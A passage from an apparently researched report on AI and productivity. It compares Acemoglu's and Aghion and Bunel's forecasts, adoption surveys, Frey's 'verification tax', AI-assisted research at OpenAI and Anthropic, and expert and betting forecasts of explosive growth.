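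A company may gain less than the increase in its workers' hourly output. If a support centre's agents solve 15 per cent more problems an hour but the number of customers with problems doesn't rise to match, the centre needs fewer agents. National output then rises only when the agents it no longer needs find other work. A company could gain more by reorganising around a tool that does whole tasks, but none of the trials ran long enough to measure that gain. Trials that switch AI on and off at random from one task to the next can't measure it, because companies don't reorganise for such short periods.

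### Two forecasts from one formula

Economists have nevertheless used results like these to forecast national productivity. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, and then Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, applied the same version of Hulten's rule:

TFP gain = share of GDP from tasks AI can affect × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × cost saving × labour's share of the cost

Acemoglu forecast that AI would raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel forecast 6.8 per cent, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the inputs to both forecasts side by side. The last column below shows how Acemoglu's forecast changes when one input is replaced at a time.

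| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None changed | | | 0.66% |
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

No single assumption produces the tenfold difference. Aghion and Bunel are three times as optimistic about the first input, about twice as optimistic about the second and one and a half times as optimistic about the third, and the formula multiplies these together. (Acemoglu then lowers his own figure to about 0.5 per cent, because he expects smaller savings on harder tasks.)

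The workplace experiments affect these forecasts only through the estimated cost saving. Acemoglu's figure of 27 per cent is the average of the 40 per cent that Noy and Zhang found for writing and the 14 per cent in an early version of the customer-support study. Replacing it with Aghion and Bunel's figure, and changing nothing else, would raise his forecast from 0.66 to 0.98 per cent. Even perfect trials would therefore settle little of the disagreement, which is mostly about how much work AI can do and how much of that work is worth handing over.

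Those two inputs are also the most likely to be out of date. The 23 per cent comes from a study of where companies would save money by replacing people with computer vision at the costs of the time. The freelance cost calculation above shows how fast such estimates can change. Korinek and colleagues let the inputs rise much further in their extreme scenario. By the MIT Stone Center's conversion, a similar formula then gives 2.1 points a year over six years, about 30 times Acemoglu's figure.

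### Why the formula fails for a superintelligence

Better inputs wouldn't make the formula reliable for a superintelligence, because it assumes that changes are small. If AI did half of all the work for free in an economy that uses only labour, the formula would give a gain of 50 per cent. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, the weak-link formula from earlier gives 35 per cent if the displaced workers do nothing, and 169 per cent if they all move to the remaining tasks. The simple formula's estimate can therefore be far too high or far too low. The approximation hardly matters for a gain as small as 0.66 per cent.

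The formula also counts only savings on things people already do. A drug for a previously untreatable disease doesn't make any current task cheaper, so it adds nothing to the estimate, and neither does a faster pace of invention. Whatever the inputs, the result is a one-time gain spread over a chosen number of years. The formula can't produce growth that keeps accelerating, so a low estimate from it isn't evidence against explosive growth.

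Acemoglu's forecast is reasonable for roughly the tools he had data on, used for the work people did in 2024. For a system that could do nearly all cognitive work, the share of GDP exposed to AI would be close to cognitive work's entire share. The fraction of that work worth automating would depend on the price of chips and electricity, and on how much checking people still insisted on. Trials with support agents and consultants don't measure either of these inputs, and METR's trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI suggests that even the cost saving will get harder to measure.

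## AI adoption and productivity in official and company data

Acemoglu and his critics disagree about how much work people will hand to AI, but surveys can at least measure how much they hand over now. The Census Bureau estimates that about a quarter of US businesses use AI. Other estimates range from half to nearly nine-tenths, mostly because they cover different firms and count different things.

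### Who uses AI, and how often

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 per cent.

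The table lists this alongside other measures. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights each firm by its number of employees. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes payment records from the spending platform Ramp and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey of 6,000 executives mentioned earlier, and Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* covers employees.

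| Population | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Census Bureau) | Any business function, past two weeks | Sept–Oct 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same, weighted by employees | Any business function, past two weeks | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US businesses in Ramp's records | Paid for an AI product that month | Sept 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in four rich countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Firm actively uses AI | Early 2026 | 69% |
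| Organisations in 97 countries (McKinsey) | Regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |
| US employees (Gallup) | A few times a year or more | Aug 2026 | 53% |
| US employees (Gallup) | A few times a week or more | Aug 2026 | 32% |
| US employees (Gallup) | Every day | Aug 2026 | 16% |

Firm size explains a lot of the spread. Most American businesses are small, and large ones use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports average usage of 41 per cent among firms with at least 250 employees and 21 per cent among those with five to nine. McKinsey's respondents often work for very large companies. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI in September, but that figure comes from Ramp's customers, who aren't a representative sample, and paying for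 a product doesn't show that anyone uses it.

Changes in wording make the Census trend hard to follow. Until November 2025, the question covered only the use of AI in "producing goods or services", which excluded a shop that used AI only for its accounts. About 12 per cent of large firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30 per cent said yes to the new one by February. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the survey has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" for ordinary AI tools. The 24.6 per cent figure predates that change.

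Firms have become fairly good at predicting their use of AI. In 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by over 25 per cent in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper described by TechInformed. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were.

### Faster than computers, but lighter use

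Workers have taken up AI faster than they took up computers or the internet. About a quarter of US workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and 37 per cent did in 1989. Roughly two in five used the internet at work in 2001, about six years after it opened fully to commercial traffic. By November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, about 41 per cent of respondents to a national survey used generative AI for work (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). AI was easier to take up because most workers already had computers.

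When the productivity surge of the 1990s began, about half of American workers used a computer on the job. About the same share now use AI at least a few times a year, so a shortage of users can't by itself explain why there has been no similar surge. A more likely explanation is that workers spend less time using AI than they spent using computers. A bookkeeper in 1995 might have spent most of the day at a computer, while the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

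The share of employees using AI every day rose from 10 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 16 per cent a year later, based on the earlier figures in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. The share is now 44 per cent in technology and 29 per cent in finance, but between 8 and 17 per cent in most other industries.

Time savings are just as uneven. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers over the summer. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 per cent who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all hours saved.

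These answers imply that the average worker saves at least 0.96 hours a week, or 2.4 per cent of a 40-hour week. That minimum assumes the heaviest savers save exactly eight hours and the other 24 per cent exactly one. Spread over the nearly four years since ChatGPT's release, it would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, provided people spent all the saved time producing something. That is a meaningful effect, but the estimate depends on workers' guesses, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

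Managers don't see much of this gain. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives say AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity over the past three years. Benaich notes that 37 per cent of respondents to McKinsey's survey credit AI with some increase in operating profit. Workers may spend some of the saved time on longer breaks, or on better work that earns nothing extra.

### Building data centres and using AI

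US GDP grew by about 1.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, partly because companies were investing heavily in AI. Output per hour grew by 2.4 per cent over the year, according to revised BLS data.

Building data centres raises GDP even if nobody ever uses them. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and its spending on domestically built data centres rises from $1 to $2. That adds one percentage point to growth that year. If the spending stays at $2 the next year, it adds nothing to growth. Output per hour may hardly change in either year, because construction adds to hours worked as well as to output.

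If a law firm pays $100,000 for an AI service and handles no more cases, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises, but the law firm's falls by the same amount, because statisticians count each business's sales minus its purchases from other businesses. GDP rises only if the firm does more legal work, or if the people and money it saves go into producing something else. An economy can therefore produce far more AI each year without much change in total output.

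Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, notes that the largest data-centre operators spent over $300 billion on data centres, chips and grid capacity in 2025, and that growth would look flatter without this spending. Its direct effect on GDP is smaller than the total because some of the chips are imported. Still, strong GDP growth in 2026 is mainly evidence of an investment boom, and output per hour is a better measure of the effects of using AI.

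### Correcting for how hard people work

Output per hour can also rise because people are busier. A restaurant with the same cooks and stoves might serve 60 dinners on a quiet night and 90 on a busy one. Its output per hour goes up by half, although nobody has learned to cook faster.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a productivity series that removes this effect. Its economists can't observe effort directly, so they infer it from working hours. When orders surge, firms usually lengthen the working week and work people and machines harder, so unusually long hours suggest unusually high effort. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026) reports that productivity grew by 0.2 per cent on this measure over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, compared with 1.8 per cent on the official measure.

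The comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. The 1.8 per cent is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, while the 0.2 per cent covers a whole year. Frey calls both labour productivity, but the San Francisco Fed describes its series as total factor productivity, which normally grows more slowly. Both numbers are three quarters older than the latest BLS figure.

AI may lead people to work harder. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, 66 per cent of workers at workplaces where almost everyone uses AI say their employer has expected more of them since it became available, compared with 25 per cent where only a few people use it. Some of the extra output could come from workers trying to meet those expectations.

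### Frey's verification tax

Frey expects AI to raise productivity by less than computers did, even if the systems are very good. Computers made it faster to calculate and to find things, and people could mostly rely on the result. A spreadsheet can pass on a wrong number, but it doesn't make up its own arithmetic. AI produces finished-looking work that can be wrong in plausible ways, so somebody who understands the subject has to check it. Frey calls this the "verification tax":

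net time saved = time saved producing the draft − time spent checking it

In April 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in one of its court filings. Frey also fears that companies will hire fewer junior staff because AI can write first drafts, and will therefore train fewer of the experts they need to check those drafts.

His evidence comes from the early trials described above, in which AI helped support agents but slowed experienced programmers. Those results fit his argument, since a support answer is easier to check than a change to a large program, but they don't show how large the tax is now. People also check human work, so only the extra checking that AI requires should count against it. For example, a law firm partner may already read every draft a junior lawyer writes.

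Much of the tax could disappear as AI becomes more reliable. Suppose a check costs $100 and catches any mistake, and a missed mistake costs $5,000. If one draft in ten has a mistake, skipping the check costs $500 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If one in a hundred does, skipping it costs $50, so a sensible manager stops checking. If a mistake would cost $1 million, checking is worthwhile until the error rate falls below one in 10,000. Frey's bottleneck may therefore last much longer in medicine or bridge design than in advertising.

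Rules could also preserve the time people spend checking AI output. A federal judge in Texas requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted text by traditional legal research. Under that rule, even a superintelligence that never invented a citation would not save those lawyers any checking time.

### Inside the companies that build AI

If light use explains the small effects, companies that use AI heavily should gain much more from it. AI developers are an obvious test because they have expert staff, plenty of computing power and work that is almost entirely digital.

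According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August, and the median researcher was using over $600 of AI a day at list prices. EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median had reached $2,400 a day by October. At that rate, a working year of use would come to about $600,000 per researcher.

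EconoTimes also gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human help:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the table doesn't isolate improvements in the models. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

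The gap between those two rates shows how a weak link can form inside one firm. Suppose a team splits its time equally between the two jobs and does by hand whatever the agents fail at, with no time lost on checking. Its human work falls from 100 hours to 48, so it can do about 2.1 times as much. But serving code now takes up 37.5 of those 48 hours. Making the agents perfect at monitoring would raise the team's output to 2.7 times its original level, and raising their success rate at serving code from 25 to 50 per cent would raise it slightly more.

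OpenAI expects this shift. It says the least automatable tasks will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more too. High-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what its agents produce. However, a company can move staff to the slow tasks and has a strong incentive to train models on them. The 25 per cent is therefore evidence of a current weak link, but it gives little indication of how long that weak link will last.

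OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's computing power or 40 per cent of its people. If output falls in proportion to headcount, giving up 40 per cent of the staff means the agents multiply research output by about 1.7. That is probably too high, because the remaining people would have more computing power each. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function with constant returns to scale, the two answers together imply a factor of only about 1.2. These estimates are imprecise because the question was hypothetical, but both are far below what the count of agent workdays might suggest.

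Evidence from Anthropic suggests a somewhat larger effect. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing its staff. According to Lorica's (2026) summary of their findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and the researchers tentatively attribute 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If so, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times its old level, and AI raised it by about two-thirds. Anthropic's engineers, as noted earlier, reported becoming about four times as productive, so much of their individual gains seems not to have translated into faster model improvement.

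METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a pace of 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) thinks benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating from METR's tests, the best models should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks 26.7 hours long. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the length implied by OpenAI's internal data, which is about 12 minutes.

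That number depends heavily on the 80 per cent threshold. Agents succeed at nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks but reach 80 per cent only on tasks of 12 minutes, so they are probably failing for reasons other than length, such as vague instructions or missing files. Naam himself lists the objection that some assigned tasks are impossible. If a tenth are impossible, a model has to succeed at 89 per cent of the others to reach the threshold. His comparison is still good evidence that success on tidy tests overstates reliability at work, which is what matters for Frey's argument.

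### Small, delayed or unmeasured effects

The figures could mean that AI's effects are small, that they are still to come, or that the statistics are missing them.

The simplest explanation is that the AI tools of 2023 to 2025 had small effects. Most people used them lightly, the gains were concentrated in a few jobs, and executives noticed little effect. Yotzov and colleagues find that executives expect a productivity gain of only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

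The case for delayed effects rests mainly on how recently AI became good at long tasks. In March, agents finished 13 per cent of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, so they could hardly have changed the national statistics by September. Messer, who founded an AI company, expects the gains to appear within five to eight years, compared with about 15 years for computers. Firms also still have a lot to reorganise. According to Gallup, only 14 per cent of employees at organisations that have introduced AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) found that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

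The same answers weaken the J-curve version of the third explanation, in which measured productivity is too low while companies invest heavily in new routines. If few companies are changing their routines, companies probably aren't making much of this hidden investment yet. Free advice from chatbots is more likely to be an unmeasured benefit, but it would make people better off without ever raising official output per hour.

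Future data could help to separate the three:

| Future figure | Small effects | Delayed effects | Unmeasured effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour in industries that use AI most, compared with others | Little difference, even as use deepens | Pulls ahead, most of all where firms reorganise | Little difference |
| Share of firms reporting higher profits from AI | Stays near 37% | Rises some time after use does | May rise without higher measured output |
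| Households' spending on advice that chatbots give free | Little change | Depends on price and demand | Falls, while people get more advice |

Most people will watch national productivity growth, but it varies too much from year to year for a modest effect to be clear. In a typical year it differs from its average by about 1.5 percentage points. If that variation is random, it would take about 36 years to be reasonably sure that growth had risen by half a percentage point, which is roughly what the executives expect. It would take about nine years to confirm a rise of one point, and two or three years to confirm a rise of two points. Growth of 10 per cent a year would be noticeable almost at once, though statisticians would still have to rule out a recovery from a slump.

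## What economists, AI researchers and forecasters expect

The statistics will take years to show a modest effect, so anyone planning for AI has to rely partly on expert judgement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting contests, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran between October 2025 and February 2026. It took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

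Respondents first forecast the US economy without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, then made separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and "rapid" progress. In the rapid scenario, by the end of 2030 AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and does them as cheaply and reliably. It can finish years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario describes only what AI can do, so companies may not yet be using it. Economists gave it a 14 per cent chance on average, superforecasters 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent.

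| Median forecast of yearly US GDP growth | 2025–29 | 2025–29, rapid progress | 2045–49 | 2045–49, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect output per hour to grow by 4.0 per cent a year in the late 2040s. They expect GDP to grow more slowly because fewer people would work, with the share of adults who have or want a job falling from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050.

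No group's median growth forecast is close to 10 per cent, though the AI experts think growth that high is more likely than the economists do. Assuming rapid progress, the AI experts' combined forecasts for the late 2040s give at least a 10 per cent chance of growth of 10 per cent or more. The economists' combined forecasts give a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent.

The survey's sample is a weakness. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 147, about 3 per cent, finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group they had picked for being well known, such as Nobel prize winners. The survey isn't the work of people sceptical of explosive growth, since Phil Trammell and Basil Halperin, who helped write it, have also co-written papers on how AI could cause such growth.

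The Kent Clark Center polls prominent economists, whose comments on AI are just as divided. In the earlier of two polls, Richard Thaler asked why AI should raise growth if the internet and smartphones hadn't. In the later one, Chad Syverson expected substantial gains within ten years, while Acemoglu said the necessary applications "aren't around yet" (Kent Clark Center).

### Why economists expect so little from very capable AI

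The Forecasting Research Institute lists the economists' reasons in a summary with the same title as the survey. The economists expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, and they expect shortages of energy, chips and data centres. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars and possible social unrest. Some doubt that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none has done so.

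These reasons explain the forecasts for 2025–29 well enough, but those for 2045–49 less well. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030, so most of its effects would come after the earlier period anyway. But a five-year wait for a gas turbine can't hold back growth 15 years later. If robots could do most factory work as cheaply as people by 2030, growth of only 3.5 per cent in the late 2040s would need longer-lasting obstacles, such as laws or essential work that still required people.

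The survey also had no question about growth between 2030 and 2045. An economist who expected growth of 10 per cent a year through the 2030s, then a return to 3.5 per cent, would have given the same answers as one who expected no boom.

Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. The forecasts for 2025–29 make this plausible, because the public's forecasts were within 0.1 percentage points of the economists' and both were close to the 2.4 per cent average of the previous five years.

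### Predictions of double-digit growth

The best-known predictions from the AI industry are much higher. Moll and Imas quote Amodei as saying that AI could push growth to roughly 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that annual growth could reach 30 per cent or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for the economy to double more than once in the 2030s.

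*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists published estimates that range from Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points of additional growth a year to 30 points from Epoch AI's GATE model. These estimates are not all independent. The International Monetary Fund's forecast for Europe uses Acemoglu's method and almost exactly his inputs. The Penn Wharton Budget Model shares his assumption that only 23 per cent of the tasks AI can affect will be worth automating, so if that figure is too low, all three forecasts are too low. The Bank for International Settlements, which is more optimistic, based its assumption about productivity partly on an earlier forecast by Goldman Sachs.

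The highest numbers on the list aren't really predictions. A model by Korinek and Suh produces growth of 18 per cent a year if machines can do all work within 20 years. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years.

Wachter and Wachter combine share prices with industry forecasts to estimate a total of 5 to 58 percentage points of additional growth by 2030, and growth of about 7 per cent a year in the long run. Because these estimates depend partly on the industry's forecasts, they can't be used to confirm those forecasts.

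The public also seems to expect more growth when asked about AI instead of GDP. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do eight increasingly difficult cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time or effort it would save. They also asked whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. In the Anthropic model, the median answers make GDP about 8 per cent higher by 2030 than without AI. Most of that gain would have to come after mid-2026, so it would add roughly 2 percentage points a year to growth.

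The public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected almost no change in growth by 2030. The two surveys asked different people, and AI may have improved between them. But few people could work out in their heads what five separate guesses mean for GDP, so many may not realise how much growth their own expectations about AI imply. The model may also overestimate the growth that follows from those guesses.

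### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham thinks forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve, but Karger and colleagues conclude that forecasters' main disagreement is over what very capable AI would do to the economy.

Their method works like a lottery. It draws an AI scenario using the economists' probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers plausible. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates, which the method divides into four parts. For economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2025–29, the parts are:

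| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios, as individual economists see them | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Economists' disagreement about the effects of AI accounts for about 50 times as much of the spread in their forecasts as their disagreement about its progress. Individual economists' own uncertainty is much larger than either disagreement.

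The median forecasts show why the last share is so small. Economists expect growth of 3.3 per cent with rapid progress and 2.6 per cent with moderate progress. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 20 per cent or more. Raising that chance from 6.7 to 20 per cent, and lowering the chance of moderate progress to match, adds only about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. Economists differ by much more on growth in the rapid scenario, where the middle half of their forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 per cent.

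AI progress matters little in this calculation because most of these economists think it has little effect on growth. If rapid progress meant growth of 20 per cent, the same disagreement about its probability would change expected growth by more than 2 percentage points. The result describes the economists surveyed and doesn't necessarily apply to their dispute with people like Amodei.

Some evidence suggests that it does apply. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 per cent chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks (Clancy and Besiroglu). The economists in the survey consider even a third of that growth rate unlikely under fairly similar conditions. Coey also attributes most of the divide to an economic question, how much weak links matter.

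Part of this gap could still come from different assumptions about AI. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both a system that barely meets the description and a superintelligence far beyond it. Two people could give the scenario the same probability while imagining very different systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think it is small, because most respondents who departed from the description did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

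### Betting on growth

In August 2026, Moll and Andrew Ho bet $240,000 against explosive AI-driven growth, and the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on it. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US GDP per person has risen within a year to at least 15 per cent above its previous peak.

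Measuring growth from the previous peak excludes recovery from a slump. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and then rose to 108, it would have grown 20 per cent from its low but would be only 8 per cent above its old peak. The population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day count AI systems.

At these odds, the bet is worth taking for an optimist who puts the chance of such growth above 20 per cent and for a sceptic who puts it below. Moll therefore doesn't have to think such growth is impossible. He could also win the bet and still be wrong about growth. If growth reached 12 per cent a year, for example, it wouldn't meet the bet's threshold, but he and Imas consider that rate extremely unlikely.

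The odds are only a rough guide to what the two sides believe. An extra $100,000 would matter less to an optimist if everyone had become much richer, and nobody could collect after a catastrophe. Both problems make the bet less attractive to optimists, who may accept it only if they think the chance is well above 20 per cent.

### Whose forecasts have been right so far?

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic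 than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of the year. They reached 94 per cent by September.

Given these errors, 14 per cent looks too low for the rapid scenario, but the growth forecasts aren't necessarily too low. Someone could have been wrong about FrontierMath by 62 points and still have predicted the latest productivity figure almost exactly by assuming that output per hour would grow at its usual rate. Revenue is more closely related to output than a test score is, because it counts what customers pay. But $100 billion is only about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, so missing it by half would have little effect on a GDP forecast.

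Errors in forecasting AI progress could also affect the timing of growth more than its size. If AI reaches a given ability three years earlier than forecast and companies take as long as expected to adopt it, the gains arrive three years earlier but are no larger.

Economists seem to treat how fast AI will progress and how much it will affect the economy as separate questions. Karger and colleagues compared their results with a separate survey from February 2026, whose respondents thought rapid AI progress was more likely but made nearly the same economic forecasts. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan expected to lose a bet with the researcher Matthew Barnett about AI's abilities, but was ready to bet against him again on growth. Barnett had already bet another sceptic that world output or energy use would rise 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single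 year before 2043.

So far, sceptics like Caplan have been right about output, but most models in which growth eventually explodes also predict fairly ordinary growth while people still do most of the work. There has not yet been an economy in which AI can do nearly everything, so neither side has a track record on the question they disagree about most.

### Incentives and starting beliefs

Optimistic forecasts help AI executives raise money. By Todd's scoring, their predictions about AI have still had some value, but this incentive is a reason for caution about their GDP predictions, where they have no comparable record. Academic economists have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect, and a forecast near the historical average is unlikely to embarrass them.

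Each side also knows a different part of the problem. People who build AI see new systems first, but their own work is unusually easy to automate, and Moll and Imas think they extrapolate from that work to the rest of the economy. Moll and Imas also suggest motivated reasoning and the appeal of elegant growth models as explanations. Extrapolation is plausible because OpenAI's researchers use AI far more heavily than most executives do.

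Economists can make the opposite mistake of ruling out faster growth because it has no precedent. That reasoning would have ruled out the Industrial Revolution, and their data come from economies in which people were essential to nearly all production.

Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), by a self-described sceptic, notes that the two groups stay far apart even when they have incentives to find common ground. It suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. Different starting beliefs can leave people disagreeing widely even after they see the same evidence. If that evidence is ten times as likely under explosive growth as under ordinary growth, someone who started with a 25 per cent chance of explosive growth should now put it at 77 per cent. Someone who started at one in 1,000 should put it at only 1 per cent.

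Epoch AI finds it hard to justify being as confident as the second person was at the start. But if that person reasons correctly, another impressive benchmark score won't change their estimate much. To reach even odds, they would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely with explosive growth as without it. Several years of rapidly rising output per hour would be far more likely than a benchmark score to provide that evidence.
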